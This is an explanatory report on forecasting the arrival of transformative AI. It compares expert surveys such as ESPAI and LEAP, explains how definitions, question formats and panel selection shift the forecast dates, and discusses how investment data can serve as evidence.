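# Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive: expert elicitation and investment data

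## What is being forecast, and by what routes

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so forecasters estimate the probability that it will exist by a given year, such as 2030, 2040 or 2100. They base these estimates on the judgement of people who build AI or study its effects, and on records of the money, computing power and research effort going into the field. The arrival date matters to governments, companies and safety researchers because it affects how long they have to prepare.

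One current forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition concerns what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects, but the two concepts are closely related. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecasts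 were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Results like this tend to be reported as "experts expect AGI in 2050", which omits the condition that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying each figure by the 80% chance that it does gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100, which moves the even-odds year to about 2057. This calculation is rough, because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same person. The single year also omits the 20% chance of arrival by 2039 and the 20% chance of no arrival by 2100, and someone who plans only for 2050 would be badly prepared for either.

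Forecasts of a single year are also unstable. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65% in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They also judged it likely that an AI able to replace all of an AI company's human researchers would arrive during 2027. Less than three months earlier, Lifland's own median forecast for that researcher milestone was about 2030. A report by the evaluation group METR contributed most to the change. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

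In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered the same report and put the chance of reaching the researcher milestone in 2027 at a little under 50%. If each forecaster named a single year, one would say 2027 and the other a later year, though their probabilities may be only a few percentage points apart.

### Reading an arrival distribution

An arrival distribution gives, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. The two distributions in this table are invented.

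| By the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2% | 15% |
| 2035 | 10% | 30% |
| 2040 | 25% | 40% |
| 2045 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 75% | 55% |
| 2060 | 90% | 62% |
| 2100 | 97% | 75% |
| *Left over: after 2100* | 1% | 10% |
| *Left over: never* | 2% | 15% |

The median year is the year by which the event is 50% likely to have happened. A and B both have a median of 2045, but their forecasts are very different. The figures down to the 2100 row are cumulative, so subtracting one row from a later one gives the chance of arrival in between. A gives a 25% chance of arrival from 2046 to 2050, and B gives 5%. The middle half of A's probability covers ten years, from 2040 to 2050, while B's runs from about 2033 to 2100. For someone deciding what to have ready by 2030, the chance of arrival by then is 2% in A's forecast and 15% in B's.

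People rarely give a full probability distribution. For each milestone, respondents to the main survey of AI researchers give three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst then fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and combines the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). A published distribution therefore depends on the analyst's choices as well as the respondents' beliefs.

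Summaries of forecasts can easily omit the probability given to "never". If it exceeds 50%, the forecast has no median year. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked respondents for the years at which "high-level machine intelligence" would reach 10%, 50% and 90% probability, and offered a box marked "never". Two people ticked it for 10%, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%. The published averages left those people out, so the median for the 90% question is the middle answer among the roughly 142 people who named a year. Counting the other 28 as later than any named year would move the middle from about the 71st person to about the 85th, which would either leave the median date unchanged or make it later. The survey also shows why forecasters usually quote medians. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and a handful of very late answers pulled the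 mean decades past the median.

Time passing changes a distribution even when nothing else does. Write F(t) for the probability of arrival by year t. If year s comes and the event has not happened, the probability of arrival by a later year t becomes

(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

If 2040 ends without transformative AI and neither forecaster has learned anything else, A's median moves from 2045 to about 2047, and B's moves to about 2085. B had placed a lot of probability on early arrival, so once those years have passed, most of B's remaining probability is on futures where progress is slow. A forecaster whose date moves back by more than a year each year is therefore not necessarily being evasive, and the reader needs the whole probability distribution to tell.

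Median forecasts have moved both earlier and later. On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, the median date for AGI was 50 years away in 2020. By February 2026 it was 2033, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, though 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that both dates were two years later than they had been a year before.

A chart of many people's medians, such as the one in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, shows mainly how much forecasters disagree. The range around each person's median shows how unsure that person is. Many distributions also rest on an assumption about the world. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to suppose that science continues without major disruption. The AI Futures Project, which includes Lifland, acknowledges in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had been unclear on this point, with some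 of its forecasters allowing for a deliberate slowdown and others not. Its dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a reader who thinks governments may step in would expect later dates.

### Technologists and economists

Technologists are the machine-learning researchers and AI company staff who build or study AI systems. The rule a survey uses to find them affects who is included. The research group AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) since 2016, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round. That round invited people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues. This rule probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at such venues. The researchers who ran the survey acknowledge this limitation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek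 lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article. "Expert" can also be a broader term than "technologist". One of the four groups that Müller and Bostrom polled had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and most of its members did no technical work.

The economists who make these forecasts are mostly academics and policy economists who study growth, work or AI. Ezra Karger and colleagues questioned 69 of them for a 2026 study, along with 27 AI industry specialists and 25 AI policy specialists, according to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* Participants weighed three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 and estimated how each would affect economic growth. These growth estimates are conditional forecasts, meaning that each one assumes a particular scenario happens. LEAP combines economists and technologists into a single "expert" figure, so its 2050 date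 is not a separate forecast from either group. Both projects also include superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments and don't need special knowledge of AI.

Both groups are worth asking because of how the event is defined. Technologists know what the systems can do and what is holding them back. But an industrial revolution happens to an economy, and a capable system does not change output until firms adopt it, regulators allow it and managers rearrange work around it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander forecasts the two steps separately. He gives a 50% chance that AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034, and a 50% chance that the "diffusion gap", the wait from that point until AI actually does half of knowledge work, will last less than ten years. Medians of two uncertain quantities do not strictly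 add, but the sum suggests that working life will change in the 2040s, about a decade after AI becomes that capable.

Economists have studied gaps like this one. Alexander estimates that the personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in them. People dispute how well that precedent applies to AI, since no personal computer could plan its own roll-out. If a sufficiently capable AI can, the gap might be very short, and past technologies would be a poor guide. If regulation and habit set the pace, the transformation could come long after the date a technologist forecasts for the system.

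### Two routes, and three uses of investment data

One route is elicitation, a structured procedure for getting people to state their beliefs as probabilities. Respondents can take account of anything, including things nobody has measured, but if they give only a number, others cannot inspect the reasoning behind it.

The other route starts from resources. In its simplest form a forecaster picks a measurable input, estimates how much of it transformative AI would need, and works out when the trend gets there. Take effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the requirement is 1,000 times what today's best system used, and effective compute grows fourfold a year, then

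years to wait = log(1,000) / log(4) ≈ 5.

At twofold growth the wait is ten years. The figures are made up, but they show how this method produces a distribution. The forecaster spreads probability over possible requirements and growth rates, and each combination yields a date. Readers can inspect each step, but the forecaster still has to estimate the requirement by judgement. In their August 2026 update, the AI Futures forecasters used three measures to estimate when AI would reach a milestone in automated coding: the length of task that AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers, and the leading company's revenue. Daniel Kokotajlo found it striking that all three gave nearly the same date. He had also guessed the parameters for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

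Using investment as a model input, as in the compute example, treats it as a cause because more spending buys more computing power and research, which bring the date closer.

Investment is also evidence of what investors expect, whether or not the spending speeds up AI development. A company that builds data centres is betting on future revenue, and so are the shareholders who fund it. These bets can be wrong. Explaining their forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some LEAP panellists attributed high valuations and the rapid building of data centres to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues dramatically without any growth in staff.

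Finally, investment data can be a reason to revise an older survey result. AI Impacts collected its latest ESPAI round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, so anyone using it now has about two years of spending figures that the respondents never saw. If spending exceeded what they expected, that is a reason to move their dates earlier. If it rose steeply but no more than they expected, their answers already reflect it, and moving the dates would count the same fact twice.

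### A short chronology

Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 computer scientists in 1972, and small polls at AI conferences followed from 2006. The work listed below is larger or more systematic. Any of it from before 2025 records what people believed before they had seen the current generation of AI systems.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced the 2020 estimate by modelling the computing power that transformative AI would need, rather than by surveying a panel. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which differed from the surveys because experts and superforecasters debated their forecasts as well as giving them. The institute followed it with LEAP, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* as a monthly survey.

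| Date of the answers | Work | Who took part | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 of 549 people invited, in four groups | History |
| 2016 | ESPAI, first round | 352 machine-learning authors | History |
| 2018 | Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Attendees of three AI conferences | History |
| 2020 | Ajeya Cotra's estimate from computing power | No panel | History |
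| 2022 | ESPAI, second round | 738 researchers | History |
| 2022 | XPT | 80 experts, 89 superforecasters | History |
| 2023 | ESPAI, third round | 2,778 researchers | History |
| December 2024 | ESPAI, fourth round | 1,580 researchers, from 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations | History, though published in September 2026 |
| 2025 onwards | LEAP | 339 experts at launch, plus superforecasters and the public | Current |
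| Published 2026 | Karger and colleagues | 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters, 401 members of the public | Current |

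## Defining the event and wording the questions

Survey respondents can't give comparable answers when asked when AI will have changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Historians still disagree about when that revolution began, and two respondents who agreed about everything AI will do could name dates decades apart. Survey designers therefore ask about an event that is easier to recognise. The choice of event and the wording of the question can change the answer by half a century.

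### The definitions in use

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) explains the two definitions that AI Impacts gives machine-learning researchers in ESPAI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

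Both bars are very high. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out that "every task" is very different from most tasks and includes physical ones. A system that could do everything except rewire an old house would fail the test, although it might have transformed the economy years earlier. A forecaster who uses the HLMI date for transformative AI may therefore be setting it too late. "Feasibility" is also ambiguous. For 39 narrower tasks in the same survey, Grace and colleagues told respondents that a task is feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it in under a year, should it choose to. The HLMI definition doesn't explain the term, so some respondents may date when the machines exist and others when somebody could build them.

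LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and sets the bar at a 90th-percentile professional. It allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, so an AI accountant at four times an accountant's salary would pass, though few firms would want one. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 LEAP results sets a harder test, defining AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The panel's median of 2050 applies to the 90th-percentile definition, not to the one in the footnote.

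Some forecasters prefer a threshold of economic growth, such as world output rising by 15% in one year. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years; at 15% it doubles in about five. Of the usual definitions, this is the closest to the idea of transformative AI because it measures effects. It also accounts for adoption, since machines that nobody uses add nothing to output. But output can also jump for reasons unrelated to AI, such as recovery from a war, and statisticians publish growth figures late and revise them for years. And if AI caused a catastrophe instead of a boom, it would change the world enormously without crossing the threshold.

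The AI Futures Project starts with a much narrower event, the automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. Its forecasters care about this milestone because it might speed up AI research. Their later milestones include an AI that fully automates that research and one that can do all digital tasks. An automated coder could exist for some time before anyone outside the industry noticed a change in the economy. Mowshowitz warns that when people discuss timelines, "different people are talking about different things."

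| Event | What has to happen | Physical work | Cost | Adoption | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Machines beat workers at every task | Counts | Below human cost | Does not matter | No stated standard |
| FAOL | Machines could beat workers in every occupation | Counts | Below human cost | Does not matter | No stated standard |
| LEAP's AGI | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of non-physical tasks | Left out | Up to five times human cost | AI must be on sale, but nobody has to buy it | No stated standard |
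| 15% growth | World output rises 15% in a year | Counts if it adds to output | No limit, though costly machines would add little | Essential | Good enough for firms to rely on |
| Automated coder | AI could replace an AI company's coders | Left out | Affordable for that company | Does not matter | Good enough to do without the staff |

Most of these definitions are vague about reliability. "Better than a human" can mean better on average or better even at its worst. A system that drafts an excellent contract 95 times in 100 but invents a clause the other five times might beat most lawyers on average, yet a law firm would still need a lawyer to read every page. One respondent might count that system and another might not, so their dates could differ even if they agreed on how fast AI is improving.

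Surveys can use the same name for different events. Müller and Bostrom, like ESPAI, asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but they defined it as a machine that could do most professions at least as well as a typical person. Their respondents gave it even odds by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. ESPAI's first respondents, who answered about four years later and were asked about a far more demanding definition, gave even odds by 2061.

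Definitions of "AGI" vary even more. In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian article, 22.3% said such a system already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. About two-thirds therefore thought AGI already existed or was at most five years away. Five months earlier, the median LEAP expert was given a stricter definition and said 2050, even assuming AGI arrives this century.

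LEAP also asked about effects directly, using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. Level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. For AI's impact by 2040, experts on average gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. These answers imply a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2040 if the industrial revolution counts as Level 8, and 35% if it counts as Level 9. Both figures are well above the roughly 20% that the same panel's answers imply for AGI by 2039. The difference is partly because the institute reported averages for one question and medians for the other, but the experts also seem to think that AI could have an enormous impact before it meets LEAP's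 definition of AGI.

### How far the date moves

When two surveys give different forecasts, the difference can come from the wording or from the people asked. ESPAI tests the effect of wording more cleanly because AI Impacts draws all respondents from the same pool and asks some about HLMI and others about FAOL. The table gives the year by which each group's combined forecast reached 50%.

| Answers collected | HLMI | Years away | FAOL | Years away | Gap between the two dates |
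|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 | 75 years |
| June–August 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 142 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 | 56 years |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio. The 2022 figure for HLMI is 2059 in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) and 2060 in the later paper, probably because of rounding. In the earlier write-up, AI Impacts said that the HLMI timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016. The wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six years had passed, so the forecast date had moved only a year or two earlier.

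The definition affected the forecasts far more than the year of the survey did. The HLMI date moved by 19 years between 2016 and 2024, but the HLMI and FAOL dates were at least 56 years apart in every round. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved a year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, so a reader who followed only FAOL would have concluded that researchers were losing confidence in AI.

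Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL, but only one year earlier on average for the 32 narrower tasks in both rounds, and 11 of those tasks moved later. Tasks expected sooner have less room to move, but the much larger change for "every task" than for tasks that respondents could picture still suggests that part of the shift was a change of mood about AI in general.

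Adamczewski found that the HLMI results get far more coverage than the FAOL results, and he recommends combining the two. His combined curve gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Some of the difference from the published figures comes from his change to the pooling method.

The question about full automation of labor (FAOL) told respondents to ignore adoption, but even specialists can misstate it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, explains the later date for FAOL by describing it as an event that requires economic deployment as well as capability. That requirement would be a natural explanation for a gap of several decades if the question had included it.

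### Why tasks and occupations give different dates

By their literal definitions, FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation better and more cheaply. The FAOL wording is also slightly easier to satisfy, because it only requires that the machines could be built. Grace and colleagues were surprised by the gap and wrote that they did not know its cause. AI Impacts still had no clear explanation when it published the 2024 round.

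Respondents may not think of a job as a set of tasks. A nurse or a site manager also decides what needs doing next, deals with other people and takes the blame when something goes wrong. The word "tasks" may make respondents picture the self-contained exercises that researchers use to test AI, while "occupations" may make them picture a colleague. If so, the HLMI respondents were forecasting something narrower than "every task", and the FAOL date is the better guide to when machines could take over the economy's work.

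The order of the questions could matter as well. Before they reached FAOL, respondents had to say when machines could fully replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for it. Having done this, they could hardly give an early date for "all occupations". HLMI respondents did not answer these questions first. The exercise may have helped FAOL respondents answer properly, because a question about *every* occupation depends on the hardest one to automate, and HLMI respondents might have given later dates if someone had first asked them to name the hardest task. Critics of the FAOL figure could instead say that the exercise biased people towards late dates.

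Finally, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People answering about FAOL could allow for wars and collapses. A rough calculation suggests that this cannot account for much of the gap between the forecasts. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published 2023 curves, the probability of HLMI reaches 80% in 2110, the same year that the probability of FAOL reaches 50%. For disruption to explain that difference, respondents would have to believe it had a 37.5% chance of stopping the machines from arriving by then, because 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. For 2051, when the probabilities are a little over 50% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL, the required chance is about 60%. The chance that a catastrophe has happened cannot be higher in 2051 than in 2110, so disruption could explain both figures only if it mostly delayed progress and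 the world then caught up.

A third wording gave an answer close to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because each researcher judged a single area of AI, and reaching human level in one area is much less than automating every job.

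### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed-probability questions). It asked the other half for the chance that the event will have happened within a set number of years (fixed-year questions). A person with settled beliefs would give answers on the same probability curve in either format. These are the median raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski tabulated before any fitting or pooling.

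| Fixed-probability question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

| Fixed-year question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | (no question) |
| Chance within 50 years | (no question) | 10% |

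Researchers in the same survey gave different dates for HLMI depending on how the question was worded. Those asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving said 20 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years said 30% and did not reach 50% until 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second, or 2040 and 2057 counting from 2023. The published date of 2047 is a blend of the two.

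The FAOL answers are harder to compare because the two groups considered different numbers of years. The fixed-probability group gave 40 years for a 10% chance and 70 years for a 50% chance. A straight line between those points gives about 23% by year 50, more than twice the 10% that the fixed-year group gave. The same effect appears for retail salespeople. The typical fixed-year respondent gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2043, while about 85% of fixed-probability respondents named an earlier year for 50%.

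The survey does not show why this happens, but the form of the questions suggests some reasons. A respondent asked for the year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving must first suppose that it will almost certainly happen, and can express doubt only by writing a very large number. Some did, which is why the average answer is hundreds of thousands of years. A respondent asked to give a percentage for a particular year can express the same doubt by writing 0%, and may feel that a date 10 or 20 years away is too soon for so large an event. It is unclear which kind of question distorts beliefs more, so no one can say that either 2040 or 2057 is the researchers' "real" date.

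The trend toward earlier dates holds despite this effect. Even the higher of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is lower than the combined 2022 figure of 37, and the change between the two rounds was statistically significant among people who answered the fixed-probability version in both years. A forecaster can therefore trust comparisons between rounds of one survey more than comparisons between surveys that used different question forms. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, so their dates probably skew early compared with ESPAI's, which combine both forms.

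### When a forecast of a vote becomes a probability

A definition has to let someone decide later whether the event happened. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to meet this requirement in LEAP's first survey, and the result led to a dispute.

The institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee in some homes. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. No official statistic will show which scenario came true, so panellists forecast what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each one as the best match in 2030. The average expert forecast 23% for the rapid scenario.

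Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Critics objected that a share of the vote differs from the probability of an outcome. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The institute agreed and revised both its report and its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. A commenter on the announcement gives much of the credit to a critic who writes as titotal.

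The difference is large enough to matter. Write p for a panellist's probability that progress will be rapid, a for the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it was, and b for the share that would choose it anyway if it was not. The best forecast of the vote is then

p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If the panel always judged correctly and unanimously, an answer of 23% would mean a 23% probability of rapid progress. If a panellist instead expects 80% of colleagues to recognise rapid progress when it happens and 15% to see it when it hasn't, the same answer means a probability of about 12%. With shares of 90% and 20%, it means about 4%. Nobody knows which shares the panellists had in mind, or whether they worked any of this out. The question ran to more than three pages, and at least one respondent said afterwards that he had answered as if it asked for a probability. If many others did the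 same, the original report was closer to what they believed, but nobody knows how many did.

The institute chose this design because it wants to measure how accurate its panellists are, and it can score a forecast of a vote in 2030 but not a private opinion about whether progress was "rapid". It also said that the question was one of many and that its main findings did not depend on it. Critics proposed asking separately for each person's own probability and for the expected vote, which would have kept the scoring and removed the ambiguity.

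Another objection was that the scale had no option for progress slower than the "slow" scenario, which already describes substantial advances. A panellist who expected AI to stall therefore had to choose the same category as one who expected steady improvement. The institute replied that "best match" covers such cases, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. People who disagree that much about what AI can already do will give the same answer for different reasons, whatever the scale.

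LEAP's AGI question also relies on a vote, but it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. A majority either agrees or does not, so the experts' 80% is a genuine probability, though of the panel agreeing rather than of AGI existing. Panellists who expect their colleagues to be reluctant to agree should therefore give a lower probability than they would for AGI itself.

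### Percentages and "1 in X"

The scale on which people write their answer can matter even more than the definition. In an earlier survey, published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when respondents had to write a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they had to write "1 in X" and were given examples of rare events, such as a lightning strike, as a guide.

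Rewording a question changes answers much less when respondents use the same scale. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that people underestimate how robust ESPAI's methods are, and ESPAI's extinction questions provide some support for this. In 2023 the organisers worded the question in several ways but always asked for a percentage. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This difference is modest, so most of the much larger gap in the institute's survey probably came from the scale and the examples.

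For arrival dates, this matters most in the early years of the distribution. Someone who thinks transformative AI has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of arriving next year may still write 1%, because it is the smallest percentage that comes to mind. A planner would then prepare for something a hundred times as likely as the respondent believes. The problem mostly disappears at 20% or 50%, since people rarely have trouble seeing that "1 in 5" and 20% are the same.

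### Writing a better question

Anyone writing a question about AI's arrival, or judging someone else's, can check the following points.

- Say what the AI has to do, in how much of the work, and whether it must beat a typical worker, a very good one or the best.
- Say whether physical work counts.
- Set a limit on cost and a standard of reliability.
- Choose between "could exist", "is on sale" and "is in use". If two of them matter, ask two questions.
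- Name the person, panel or statistic that will settle the matter, and keep a respondent's own probability apart from a forecast of someone else's verdict.
- State whether respondents should allow for wars, regulation and deliberate pauses, and use the same assumption in every question whose answers you intend to compare.
- Give half the respondents fixed years and the other half fixed probabilities, with a way to answer "never", and publish both results.
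- Check what respondents read just before the question, and vary the order if you can.
- Offer a "1 in X" scale as well where answers may fall below 1%.

Take a question that sounds perfectly clear: "When will AI be able to do most people's jobs?" It has no standard for "able", no limit on cost and no room for doubt. "Most people's jobs" could mean most occupations or the occupations of most workers, and a respondent who expects regulators to keep AI out of hospitals cannot tell whether that matters. A better version would read:

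> This question is about an AI system, with robots if it needs them, that any large company can buy. It can do at least 90% of the tasks in the occupations that employed more than half of US workers in 2025. On each of those tasks it matches a typical worker's quality in at least 95 of 100 attempts and costs no more than that worker's pay. Companies do not have to be using it. Taking into account anything that might slow its development, including war, regulation or a deliberate pause, what is the chance that such a system will be on sale by the end of each of these years: 2030, 2040, 2060 and 2100? What is the chance that no such system will ever be on sale?

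The other half of the respondents would read the same description and give the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, or write "never". An independent panel of occupational experts, named in advance, would test the system and decide whether it qualifies. To learn about adoption, the surveyor would separately ask, for example, for the chance that by each of those years AI does at least half of the paid work that people did in 2025.

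The thresholds of 90% and 95% are arbitrary, but with them respondents would at least be considering the same machine. This version is longer than the original, though, and LEAP's scenarios show that people lose track of a question that goes on for pages.

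## Choosing the panel and getting considered answers

A precise question takes time to read and more time to answer well. People willing to spend that time on a survey about AI may have different expectations of AI from people who aren't, so the choice of panel can also change the forecast dates. Organisers can ask thousands of researchers for a few minutes each, or a few dozen for a whole working day.

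### Three ways to build a panel

AI Impacts wanted a large panel. For the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. In a trial, they offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied much more often, so the researchers offered everyone $50. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting or deterring people with strong feelings about AI's dangers. Of the people whose addresses worked, 15% replied. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey to an estimated 16 minutes and meant that 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

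The Forecasting Research Institute wanted its standing panel, LEAP, to include the sort of experts policymakers would consult. Murphy and colleagues began with 1,773 names in four fields, found through citation counts, highly rated papers, employers and conference lists. They had to expand the list to 4,013 to get enough people, and 280 of those (about 7%) took part. Others joined through routes such as recommendations from people already invited. The 339 experts were 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff and 68 economists. Each month they receive five or six questions, with background notes and past figures, and write an explanation of each forecast, averaging 92 words. The institute pays prizes for accurate forecasts and for the best explanations. It keeps the criteria for judging explanations secret so that nobody can tailor an explanation to them.

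In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed far fewer people but asked far more of each. They sought economists who study AI, economists who study growth and technology, and famous economists such as Nobel laureates. To find industry staff, they listed the companies behind the leading models and the best-funded start-ups, then picked researchers and engineers at random from each. They found policy researchers mainly through the staff directories of US think tanks and research institutions. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 finished, and 121 of those met the criteria for inclusion.

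Participants spent eight hours on average, which left room for the researchers to write back when someone's answers contradicted each other and invite a correction. In ESPAI, a shorter survey, 206 people gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later year than by an earlier one. This is impossible, since anything that has happened by the earlier year has also happened by the later one, and Grace and colleagues could only throw those answers away.

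| | ESPAI, 2023 | LEAP, first three waves | Karger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who took part | 2,778 | 339 | 121 |
| Share of those approached who replied | 15% | About 7% | 3% |
| Time spent | 16 minutes | 44 minutes per survey (median) | 8 hours (average) |
| Pay | $50 | $2,000 a year for 12 surveys | $100 an hour, for 5 to 10 hours |
| Prizes | None | Accuracy and explanations | Explanations only |
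| Written reasons | Few | For every forecast | For the main forecasts |

Karger and colleagues did not ask when transformative AI would arrive, so their panel is more useful for forecasting the effects of AI than its arrival date.

### Who is missing, and which way that moves the dates

A low response rate does no harm if the people who ignore the invitation would have given the same answers as those who accept it. When one group replies less than others, the error in the average is roughly

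(the group's share of respondents − its share of everyone invited) × (how far its answers differ from everyone else's).

Grace and colleagues published enough information to estimate how non-response affected the average forecast. They looked up public details of 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question, so their share of everyone invited was perhaps 46%. Correcting for this 7-point difference would move the average date earlier by about 0.07 × 11 years, which is less than one year. This supports Katja Grace's argument in AI Impacts' FAQ that an unbiased sample would expect AI sooner, but the shift is much smaller than the 17-year difference between the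 forecasts from ESPAI's two question formats.

ESPAI doesn't seem to have attracted many enthusiasts either, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. But this also means that most of the published dates come from people who had given the subject limited thought before spending a quarter of an hour on it.

Company staff are the harder gap to fill. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among ESPAI's respondents as among those who didn't respond, and ESPAI didn't invite people who no longer publish. LEAP invited company staff directly, but people at the top AI companies made up 18% of its invitees and 8% of its respondents. Including more company staff would probably make the forecast dates earlier, for both good and bad reasons. They see systems months before anyone else does. They also tend to hold shares whose value depends on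 AI succeeding, and someone who thought transformative AI was a century off would have been less likely to take the job. An outsider can't tell how much each of these contributes to an early date, so a forecaster should look at company staff's answers separately before deciding how much weight to give them.

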